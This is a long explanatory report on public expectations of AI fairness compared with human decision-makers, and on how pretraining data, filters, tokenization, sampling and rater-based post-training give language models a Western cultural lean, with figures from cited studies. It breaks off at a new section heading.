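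Participants chose the algorithm about equally often whether the painting preferences were secret (63.3%) or visible (63.9%). Those who stood to lose from favouritism chose it about as often as those who stood to gain. Participants had noticed the information, because they rated decisions about a third of a point less fair, on a seven-point scale, when the decision-maker knew the preferences.

A shared taste in paintings is a very weak reason for favouritism, and the human decision-makers showed no sign of acting on it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who expect a decision-maker to hold their sex or race against them. Participants also chose between one stranger and the combined views of several hundred people, so some may have preferred the crowd to the individual. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, which is some evidence against this explanation.

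After seeing the results, participants rated the human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's, even when Chugunova and Luhan accounted for how the tokens had been divided. Participants objected most to inconsistent decisions, such as those that followed one principle of fairness for the coin toss and another for the puzzle, and rated them about 1.4 points lower. The algorithm was inconsistent 13% of the time and the humans only 3%, but participants penalized the algorithm's inconsistency no more harshly than the humans'. In the loan experiment, by contrast, participants judged the model more severely than the analyst after the same mistakes.

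### Who the human alternative is

People may care more about impartiality when they have a serious reason to suspect the human decision-maker of bias. In three experiments, Pethig and Kroenung had Americans choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator, and varied only whether the human was a man or a woman.

In the first experiment, 76 unemployed women and 42 unemployed men chose who would assess their chances of finding work. They could win 50 cents if they received a better assessment than another participant. In the second experiment, 164 women and 226 men imagined applying for their dream job.

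| Participants | Chose the algorithm over a man | Chose the algorithm over a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed women | 66% | 39% |
| Unemployed men | 60% | 71% |
| Women imagining a job application | 46% | 25% |
| Men imagining a job application | 26% | 36% |

Women were significantly more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man. Men tended to choose it more often when the alternative was a woman, but this tendency was weaker, and the differences among men were not statistically significant. Both sexes may expect better treatment from an evaluator of their own sex.

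Participants in the experiments were told to choose whichever evaluator would give them the best chance. A woman who picks a female evaluator over an algorithm might think the evaluator is more objective or hope she will favour another woman. In the third experiment, participants therefore also rated how objective they expected each evaluator to be on an 11-point scale. The 288 women rated the algorithm 0.60 points above a male manager but 0.27 points below a female one. The difference between these two comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but women who rated the algorithm as more objective than the human tended to prefer it.

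The evidence is weaker than the first two experiments suggest. In the job application experiment, the difference among women was not significant in the original sample, and Pethig and Kroenung then recruited 200 more people. They disclosed this, but adding participants after seeing a result increases the risk of a false positive. Participants in the second and third experiments also preferred a human overall. Only 33% of those imagining a job application chose the algorithm, and in the third experiment even women facing a male manager slightly preferred him to the algorithm.

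Pethig and Kroenung compared women with men but did not compare people who had experienced discrimination with people who had not. A woman who has lost a promotion to a less qualified man has a particular reason to distrust male managers, but she may also expect software to discriminate against her. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* gives reasons for this doubt, including algorithms that showed ads for science and technology careers to men more often than to women. The design of the system could matter too. Chugunova and Luhan cite a 2022 study in which removing information about gender from a hiring algorithm made participants of both sexes more willing to choose it.

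People's own interests also affect what they consider fair. Mok and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when its decision favoured them, even if it was obviously biased against a demographic group. In the redistribution experiment, participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they expected a person to let them keep more. People disadvantaged by a biased system therefore have more reason to question it than those who benefit. But to do so they need to know how it treats others, and a rejected applicant usually sees only their own result.

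### What a single survey question misses

Mentioning a human decision-maker can change how people see AI. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with AI making the selection and once with human recruiters. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first.

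The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that the order in which respondents considered humans and AI affected their answers. Those who had just thought about human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI, and those who had just thought about AI worried more about discrimination by humans. Both effects favoured AI, although respondents had learned nothing about how any particular system treats applicants.

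The university's two announcements give the direction of these shifts but not their size, which could be very small, since a sample of 11,000 is large enough to detect slight changes. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter, one of the researchers, still sees a danger that people who want the public to accept AI could talk about the failings of human recruiters without ever showing that their own system is fair.

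Because of the order effect, a survey that asks only about AI or only about human recruiters can mislead. People worry most about AI before they have compared it with anything, and they worry least about human recruiters when asked only about them. Comparing the results of two such surveys therefore makes AI look worse, relative to humans, than it would to respondents who had considered both. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, for example, 67% of American adults had concerns about the fairness of algorithmic decisions, but that figure alone cannot show whether they would have worried more about decisions made by a human.

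Even when a survey asks both questions, the answers depend on their order, so they don't reveal a true opinion. A better survey would randomize the order and report the results for each. Either order can resemble a real situation. An applicant who reads that AI will screen their CV may think only about AI, while one who has just had a hostile interview already has a human in mind.

The polling company Ipsos asks in its annual survey whether respondents trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group, and whether they trust people not to. TrendWatching's *54% trust AI not to discriminate, outpacing trust in humans* reports that 54% of respondents in 2024 trusted AI in this respect. In 29 of the 32 countries, fewer respondents trusted people than trusted AI. Ipsos has kept both questions in its more recent surveys, and Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) includes them in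 a chart of responses up to 2025.

This survey is the broadest evidence that many people expect less discrimination from AI, and it comes from well beyond the United States. But respondents agreed or disagreed with separate statements about AI and people, so they didn't compare the two directly. "People" is also a wide category that includes the most prejudiced people a respondent has met, so the same respondent might trust a trained recruiter more than AI.

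Even people who expect AI to discriminate less may not want it to decide. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. In every country, a strong majority preferred a human decision-maker. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) had reported preliminary results in which people were about evenly divided, and many switched to the algorithm after reading a brief account of the data behind it. The samples and scenarios differed, so these results do not show that opinion turned against algorithms.

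Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. They were still far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with AI as a tool. People may prefer a human decision-maker because they want to explain themselves or appeal to someone, even if they do not think the human is less biased.

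### When the expectation appears, weakens or reverses

People seem most likely to expect impartiality from a machine when they compare it with a person they suspect of prejudice. The Exeter survey, which has the largest sample, supports this, and the experiments with women provide weaker support. The expectation probably also depends on the task. People who see hiring as adding up qualifications have more reason to trust a machine with it than people who see it as judging character.

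People are less inclined to expect machines to be fairer when they think about AI on its own or trust the human alternative, as some women did when the evaluator was another woman. They can even come to see a machine as less fair after watching it make mistakes, particularly when the mistakes affect one group, but the clearest evidence for this comes from only 179 people judging loan predictions. Visible mistakes cannot be the only cause, because people in the redistribution experiment rated the algorithm as less fair even though they did not judge its inconsistencies more harshly.

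## How skewed training data becomes skewed output

Visible mistakes can make people doubt a machine, but a language model's advice on what to serve at a wedding or how strict to be with a child can be based on one country's customs without containing an obvious mistake. This bias can enter when a crawler collects web pages, when developers discard some of them, when software splits words into pieces, when the model learns, when it picks one of several answers, and when raters reward some answers over others. Some of these steps only pass on existing bias, but others can turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

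### Which pages get into the collection

Most developers build their pretraining collections partly from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the public web and gives the copies away. Its crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows the links it finds. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method favours wikis, news sites and blogs, so it does not produce a random sample of the internet. An active minority writes most of the web's content, and people from rich, Western, highly educated countries are over-represented in that minority.

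The skew is easiest to measure in language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the world's speakers with its share of Common Crawl pages and of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models.

| Language | Speakers | Common Crawl pages | Hugging Face datasets, by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
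| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

English is the only language in the table that makes up more of the shared datasets than of the crawl. The last column somewhat understates the other languages' shares, since multilingual datasets make up another 35% of the volume. German and Japanese have far more pages than their numbers of speakers would suggest, so the skew reflects wealth and internet use as well as the dominance of English.

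A crawl from 2026 looks much the same. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, reports that English makes up 41.06% of the crawl's pages, German 5.98% and Arabic 0.65%. Czech, with about 10 million speakers, has nearly twice as many pages as Arabic, with about 370 million. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each account for about one page in a million. The program that detects a page's language probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts, so a few of these shares may be too low.

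Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives 49.6% of websites in February 2026. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) found only 22% of pages in English on the million most visited sites, and reports that earlier methods were strongly biased toward English. The first figure counts websites and the second counts pages, on different sets of sites, so they do not contradict each other outright. A model learns from the pages in its collection rather than from the whole web, and if the lower figure is closer to the truth, the crawl is adding to the imbalance.

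Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always favoured English. Since October 2024, it has added over 4,700 addresses in other languages to the list from which its crawler starts, with suggestions from 67 people. Each address can lead to many pages, but the effort is still small for a crawl that tries to cover the whole web.

Language is also only a rough guide to a writer's standpoint, because people write English in Lagos and Mumbai as well as in Chicago. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl, and found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of them. This does not mean that Americans wrote half the text, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. But the content also suggests an American skew. Ziems and colleagues found that C4 leans heavily toward Wikipedia articles, patents and American news. Because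 of such imbalances, a model has probably been trained on far more text about Christmas than about Diwali, and more about New York than about Nairobi, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025).

### What a quality filter keeps

Developers discard much of the text that web crawlers collect because it is full of duplicates, spam, abuse and personal details, and because models trained on filtered text perform better at a lower cost. But a program that selects "good writing" needs a standard to compare text against, and that standard has often been Wikipedia.

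CCNet, a filtered collection from 2020, shows how this works. Its developers trained a small model on Wikipedia articles to guess each word from the four before it. They then ran the model over the crawled pages and measured how badly it guessed. The measure, called perplexity, is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | the four preceding words) ),

where N is the number of words and p is the probability that the small model gave to the word that actually came next. If it typically gave the right word a chance of one in 200, the perplexity is 200. CCNet set a threshold for each language, and pages that looked too surprising failed.

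The formula doesn't measure whether a page is true, useful or well argued. In African American English, "he been working there" is a grammatical way to say that someone has worked somewhere for a long time. Wikipedia articles rarely contain the phrase, so a filter of this kind scores it as noise. Ziems and colleagues report that such pipelines effectively remove minority dialects and languages with little text online. The software often fails to identify those languages correctly, and their Wikipedia editions may be too small to provide a reliable standard.

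Evidence suggests that the filters used to select training data remove more text from some social groups than from others. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Other studies found racial and linguistic bias in the classifiers that developers use to remove toxic text. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) cites mapping studies in which North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the Wikipedia articles tied to a place, while much of Africa is sparsely covered. When developers include Wikipedia in a dataset and also use it to judge the other text, this geographical bias affects the dataset twice.

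The filter affects tone as well as content. Text that passes a Wikipedia-based filter is mostly Standard American English, written in the third person and in a neutral, fairly formal register with clear declarative sentences. People associate that register with impartial reference works. A model trained mainly on such prose will tend to write in the same register, whatever viewpoint the prose expresses.

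Newer filters do not always use Wikipedia. For Llama 3, Meta had an existing language model judge quality from a written definition. DataComp for Language Models used a classifier trained to separate good pages from bad, because the resulting models scored higher on general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. A filter chosen this way favors text that helps a model pass exams, which may have little to do with how people in a given region talk about marriage or illness. Developers of commercial models mostly keep their filters and data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much these newer methods remove.

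### Words with more than one meaning

A model may handle a culture poorly for reasons other than the obvious one, too little training text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found cases where a model did badly on words that must have appeared in its training data millions of times.

They built a test called CAMeL-2 from 58,086 names of people, places, dishes, drinks, clubs and religious sites, each linked to either Arab or Western culture. Every name appears in both Arabic and English, as do the 367 passages into which the names fit. In one task, the model reads a passage and has to pick out the name, for example the dish that somebody cooked. The passage stays the same when an Arab name replaces a Western one, so any difference in accuracy comes from the name. Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, produced these results:

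| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The model's scores for Arab names lag by a large margin only in Arabic, the language Arab users are most likely to ask in, and only for some types of name. They barely lag in English, which suggests that the gaps are not simply due to a lack of training data about the Arab world.

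Many Arabic names are also everyday words. "Makloube", a rice dish, also means "flipped", while "lasagna" written in Arabic letters has no second meaning. Llama 3.3 and other models of its size got barely 70% right on common Arab place names with a second meaning, while most models came close to 90% on those without one. Accuracy was highest for the Comoros, an Arab League country whose place names come from Comorian and seldom double as Arabic words.

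Arabic also shares its script with Farsi, Urdu and other languages. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks in print like the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and dishes whose names appear often in these other languages.

The way models process text seems to make this worse. Before training, software divides text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments, and gives the most frequent words their own token. A town that shares its name with a common adjective therefore gets the same token as the adjective. Models made more mistakes on single-token names than on names split into several tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which contain more of these single-token words, did worse than those with medium-sized ones.

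Naous and Xu tested this by comparing existing models that differ in many ways, rather than by retraining one model with a different vocabulary. They estimated word frequencies from a public collection because the companies keep their own data secret. The evidence about names with second meanings is stronger, because it compares how the same model handles the same kind of passage. It suggests that adding more Arabic text would help with rare names, which models also got wrong, but might do little for a town whose name also means "proposed".

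Naous and Xu also use CAMeL-2 to measure how often a model gives a Western name a higher probability than an Arab one in a sentence where only an Arab name makes sense, such as one about visiting an Arab city. The models again did better in English than in Arabic, except on food and drink, where they did poorly in both. Double meanings cannot easily explain a preference that appears in both languages, so something the models learned must contribute.

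### What a model associates with each culture

Researchers need access to a model's training documents to find out what it learned from particular ones. Few developers publish these documents, but the makers of OLMo-7B, a small open model, released its entire pretraining collection, Dolma. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses Dolma to trace what the model produced about 110 cultures back to its training data.

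The researchers gave the model openings about food and clothing, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and had it finish them 300 times for each culture and topic. They then extracted every dish and garment from the answers and searched the training text, Dolma, to see whether it could account for the model's pairing of each item with a culture.

The search, called MEMOED, first looks for documents that could have taught the model to connect, say, miso soup with Japan. Both terms must appear close enough together for the model to have processed them at once, and Japan must come up at least as often as all other cultures combined. A document where Japan is somewhat less prominent still counts if the two terms are within two sentences of each other. MEMOED then calculates what share of all documents about miso soup pass this test for Japan, and does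 the same for every other culture that the model linked to miso soup in an answer. If Japan's share is far above the average (by at least 2.6 standard deviations), the pairing counts as memorised.

Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean that the cultures ranked in the same order on both. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised item for food, but only 45 did for clothing.

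Even these items seldom appeared in the answers. Just 98 generic foods, such as chicken and rice, filled 79% of the food responses, and 110 generic garments, such as jeans and shirts, filled 91% of the clothing responses. Memorised items made up 4% of the food responses and under 1% of the clothing responses. The food share varied widely, from none of the responses for Trinidad to 42% of those for Mexico. Nearly all the generic garments occurred at least a thousand times more often in Dolma than the memorised ones.

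The model also attributed one culture's items to another. For example, it depicted South Koreans in kimonos, which it had memorised as Japanese. The more documents a culture had on a topic, the more likely its items were to appear in output about other cultures, with correlations of 0.76 for clothing and 0.72 for food. For food, the cultures that were assigned other cultures' dishes tended to have few documents of their own.

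Not all of this is bias. Most people in Trinidad and Japan do wear shirts, and a model that put every Japanese neighbour in a kimono would be worse. MEMOED also inherits the gaps in its data. It classifies biryani as Indian, and therefore as borrowed when the model mentions it for a Pakistani, although biryani is a staple in Pakistan. The kimono in Seoul is an error, however, and the empty result for Trinidad shows that the model produced little specific to Trinidad. OLMo-7B is small by current standards, and larger models memorise more, so they have probably memorised more about Trinidadian food. Whether they mention it without being asked depends partly on how they select words.

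### How choosing an answer sharpens a majority

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate rule uses those probabilities to choose one. The simplest rule picks a word at random in proportion to its probability. Developers often prefer rules that favour likely words, because unlikely ones can lead to nonsense. These rules can also make common views appear more often in the output than in the training data.

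Suppose 70% of the relevant training text supports view A and 30% supports view B, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. If it picks each answer at random in those proportions, about 70 of every 100 users who ask will get A and about 30 will get B, so the answers as a group will match the split in the text.

Most systems have a setting called temperature, written T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the software squares both numbers:

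0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

Now 84 users in 100 get view A. As the temperature falls toward zero, the system always picks the most likely answer, and all 100 get A. Neither the training text nor what the model learned from it has changed. A temperature above 1 reduces view A's share, to about 60% at T = 2.

Other rules remove rare options altogether. One of them, top-p, keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, often 95%, and discards the rest. If three views have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%, the first two add up to 96%, so the third never appears.

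Real models generate text one token at a time rather than choosing a whole opinion at once, which can weaken or reverse the effect. Suppose 70% of answers support A, split evenly among three openings at about 23% each, while the 30% that support B all begin the same way. A system that always picks the most likely opening will start with B's, although A is the majority view. Sharpening favours the most common wording, which usually but not always expresses the most common view.

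There is little direct evidence on how much these sampling rules affect cultural content. Li and colleagues suggest that items from rarely mentioned cultures are less likely to enter the short list of candidates from which a model draws. But they set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a low temperature cannot explain why generic items such as jeans and chicken filled most of OLMo-7B's answers.

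### What raters reward

Post-training can shift the balance much further. Developers usually use annotators' comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If the adjustment works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y is

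π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

Here π_ref(y) is the answer's probability before post-training, r(y) is its reward score, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β gives the reward scores more weight.

In another hypothetical example, views A and B again start at 70% and 30%, β is 0.5, and A scores one point higher than B. The exponential multiplies A's odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 7:3 to about 17:1, so A's share rises to 94.5%. If the system then runs at a temperature of 0.5, A reaches 99.7%.

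Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such comparisons, a one-point gap means that raters prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons. The raters in this example therefore disagree about as much as the original writers did, with more than a quarter preferring B. Yet after training, B makes up only about one answer in twenty, because training treats the majority's preference as a score to increase rather than a proportion to reproduce.

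The same formula can also shift output away from the majority in the data. If the raters favour B by one point, A falls from 70% to 24%. Post-training can therefore depart from the web's lean, and the result depends heavily on who the raters are.

Many public datasets come from a small or unusual group of people. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for a large safety dataset, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a small group of contractors for one of its own. OpenAssistant, an open project, recruited more than 13,000 volunteers and gathered material in 35 languages, but half of the material was in English. Of the volunteers, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

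Newer projects have tried to recruit more widely. The PRISM dataset, which began as an Oxford project, includes people from 33 countries that such datasets usually neglect, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset draws on 15,000 people in five countries. But online panels still reach only people who have signed up for them.

These figures show who took part but not what they preferred. Young men from Germany and retired women from Kenya may well agree on which of two recipes is clearer. Their backgrounds matter more when the answers concern family duties or religion, where the majority of raters could push the model in either direction. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose which raters judged which answers.

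Some developers have replaced part of the human rating with AI. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges its own answers against written principles. The first set drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Ziems and colleagues object that it relied on individualist, rights-based reasoning that other ethical traditions may not share. Anthropic has since rewritten the principles, most recently in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). Whatever the principles are, the method gives the few people who write them the influence that many raters had before.

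Developers can also use post-training to teach a model more about a culture, but no general method has emerged. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, trained three small models on 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, then tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms. The dataset features associated with better scores, such as varied vocabulary or closely related topics, differed by language and model.

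### When the output becomes training data

People publish much of what models write, and crawlers collect it for the next generation of models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined more than five million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in the AI-text detection software. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

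The share is higher on English pages than on those in other languages. It reaches 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses, local clubs and private individuals, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. A crawler might otherwise find local ways of writing about local things on those small sites. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions and norms of newer ones.

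If people wrote 76% of the text on some question and favoured view A 70% of the time, while models wrote the other 24% and favoured it at the sharpened rate of 84%, view A's overall share would be about 73.5%. A new model that learned this proportion and ran at the same temperature of 0.5 would give A about 88% of the time. One round adds only a few points, but each generation starts from the last one's result. The real effect could well be smaller, because many of the pages Visokay and colleagues counted contain human writing that a model only polished, and developers may filter out some AI text. None of the studies described here has measured whether the growth of AI text strengthens models' cultural lean.

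### Why the result sounds neutral

People rarely label their own customs. An American writing about weddings will mention "the dress" and expect readers to picture a white one, but may write "a traditional Indian wedding" when the bride wears red. A model trained on millions of such sentences learns to reproduce the majority's customs without identifying whose they are, and to label everyone else's.

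*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Culture-Gen, a 2024 study in which researchers asked models about eight topics, with and without naming a culture. When the question named no culture, the answers most closely resembled those for Western regions. The word "traditional" appeared disproportionately often when the question named a non-Western culture, but was comparatively rare for Western countries.

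The label depends on who is writing, not on the custom. One of the garments OLMo-7B had memorised for India was the "western style bridal gown". People writing about Indian weddings evidently need to explain the white dress. A model trained mostly on Indian data might call that dress Western and describe a red one simply as what brides wear.

If an answer describes the majority's customs without saying whose they are, a reader who shares them will see nothing unusual. The skew is not obvious from the tone either, because filtering training data for encyclopaedic prose makes the model sound detached even when the content is specific to one place or group.

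It is hard to tell whether an answer is neutral. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 everyday questions in English and Chinese, on subjects such as food, festivals and manners, and had AI models judge whether each answer leaned toward a particular culture. One judge rated 10% of GPT-4o's English answers neutral, while another rated 99% of the same answers neutral. When the researchers instead combined the votes of several AI judges assigned different cultural backgrounds, counting ties as neutral, the figure was 69%.

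Tan and colleagues found that asking questions in Chinese moved the models' answers toward East Asian customs without making them more neutral. In one example, about food, the answers included roast chicken and hotpot. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker who ask the same chatbot the same question can each get their own region's habits presented as the general answer, and neither will see the other's reply, which would have made the assumption obvious.

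## How far current models lean toward particular cultures and groups

To test whether a model treats one region's habits as normal, researchers usually give it questions from an international survey of values and see which countries' answers are closest to its own. They compare many answers because a single one, about wedding food for example, cannot show this.

### Placing a model on a map of values

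The best-known comparison uses the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which political scientists made to summarise differences between countries. The map is based on ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, national goals, and the qualities children should learn.

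The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and taking part in politics. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion, obedience and family, to secular-rational values.

Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, set out how a model gets its place on the map:

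1. Researchers turn each answer into a number, subtract the average answer of the people surveyed, and divide by the standard deviation.
2. They combine the ten results into two weighted sums, PC1 and PC2. The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of answers that best capture how people differ.
3. They rescale the sums to fit the published map: x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01.

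Researchers score the model's answers with the same formulas they use for human answers, so the model can be plotted as a point among the countries. They usually tell the model that it is an "average" or "typical" human being and must reply only with a number. If its answers then closely resemble those of Swedes, its version of the average person has a Swedish standpoint.

Tao and colleagues started this line of work with *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). They put the questions in English to five of OpenAI's GPT models, all now outdated, and compared the answers with data from 107 countries and territories. All five models gave answers close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

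### How steady the positions are

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. They also tested whether rewording the instructions changed a model's position. Each model answered every question under 30 versions of the instructions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative).

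Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Under neutral instructions, the other ten all fell in the self-expressive half, whether their developers were American, French or Chinese. Their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues found. The table gives some of the results. Its last column gives the number of questions on which a model's answers varied too much, by a measure explained below.

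| Model | Developed in | Self-expression (x) | Secular-rational (y) | Unsteady questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
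| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only fairly recent model among the twelve. The rest are small or, like GPT-4o, outdated.

To decide when an answer is too unsteady, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much a model's answer varies across ten runs of the same prompt, and σ_prompt how much it varies across the 30 versions of the instructions. σ_culture measures how much the twelve models' average answers differ. Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 between repeats and by 1.0 between wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.2. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25, so the noise in this model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

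The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score, and reached 5.56 in the worst case. The question on abortion was the least reliable, and the one on children's qualities was the most reliable. These figures are too low for some commercial models because Nguyen and Ahmad could not fully vary the random element in those models' answers. For Claude, they had to record σ_seed as zero.

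Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B barely moved. Small changes to a question could also matter. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the survey's wording of one question with "the role of God", that question became the least reliable of the ten.

This seriously weakens any claim that one model is "more Danish" than another, but it does much less damage to the finding that models lean West, because σ_culture compares models with each other, not with countries. If all twelve models gave the same Western answer to a question, σ_culture would shrink and the ratio would rise, even though the models shared a real lean. The friendly and combative tones also pushed the models, on average, further toward self-expression and secular values. Tone moved models within the Western part of the map more than it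 changed their overall lean.

Asking a model to answer as someone in a particular job has a similarly limited effect. Eren and colleagues had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answer as members of 234 occupations. The models' answers were more secular and closer to the group of countries that includes China when they answered as auditors and security analysts, and more traditional when they answered as members of religious occupations. For most fields of work, the answers still fell in or near the Western region.

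### Is the training data to blame?

Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to the mix of text the models had learned from. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt this. They argue that if training data decided a model's position, models built for other populations should be closer to those populations, and the ones in their study were not. They suspect that the lean reflects the test, which reduces ten English questions to two dimensions, at least as much as it reflects the models.

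Their main example is AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text. It refused to answer the question about national pride under all 30 versions, so it has no position on the map. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, AceGPT landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. They present this only as an illustration and do not endorse the method. A model without a position is not evidence against the training-data explanation. AceGPT's developers had also added the Arabic text to an existing model, which kept much of what it had learned before.

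The Chinese models are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive either. A model built in China may have learned from a lot of English text, since English dominates the web pages that developers can easily collect. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, which may bring out whatever a model learned from English sources. Some results on the vertical axis do fit the training-data explanation. The two smallest Qwen models had the most secular positions of all, and China is a very secular country. However, the larger Qwen2.5-7B was on the traditional side, more than four units below Qwen2.5-3B. Both models come from the same company and presumably learned from similar text, so something besides the data must affect a model's position.

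*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) also found that models do not favour their home country. The study had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model rate the importance of God from 1 to 10 while playing people of a given country, sex, age and education. It then measured how far each model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match those of real people with the same traits. The Polish survey data were missing, so Slovaks stood in for Poles. The worst match was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese people, at 44% of the largest possible distance, or about four points on the scale. But Qwen3-4B was by far the smallest of the three models, and one question about God is a narrow basis for judging a culture.

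A better test is to change the training data and keep everything else the same. Czolgowski and Iyasele did this on a small scale, giving the Polish model fewer than 1,200 extra training examples taken from how the five groups it represented worst had answered other survey questions. Its mismatch on the question about God fell by 16.8%, and its match with all five groups improved. However, the groups it represented worst were now older Chinese people rather than Americans.

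Even tiny amounts of training data can shift a model's answers, but the Western lean may come partly or wholly from post-training rather than from the mix of text in pretraining. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite David Rozado's finding that chatbots leaned to the political left, while the same kinds of model were fairly neutral before post-training. They also cite an experiment in which English examples of Japanese moral norms made a model more Japanese in outlook than Japanese-language examples of Western norms did. If that holds more widely, counting the languages in the training data is a poor way to predict a model's values.

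### Asking in another language

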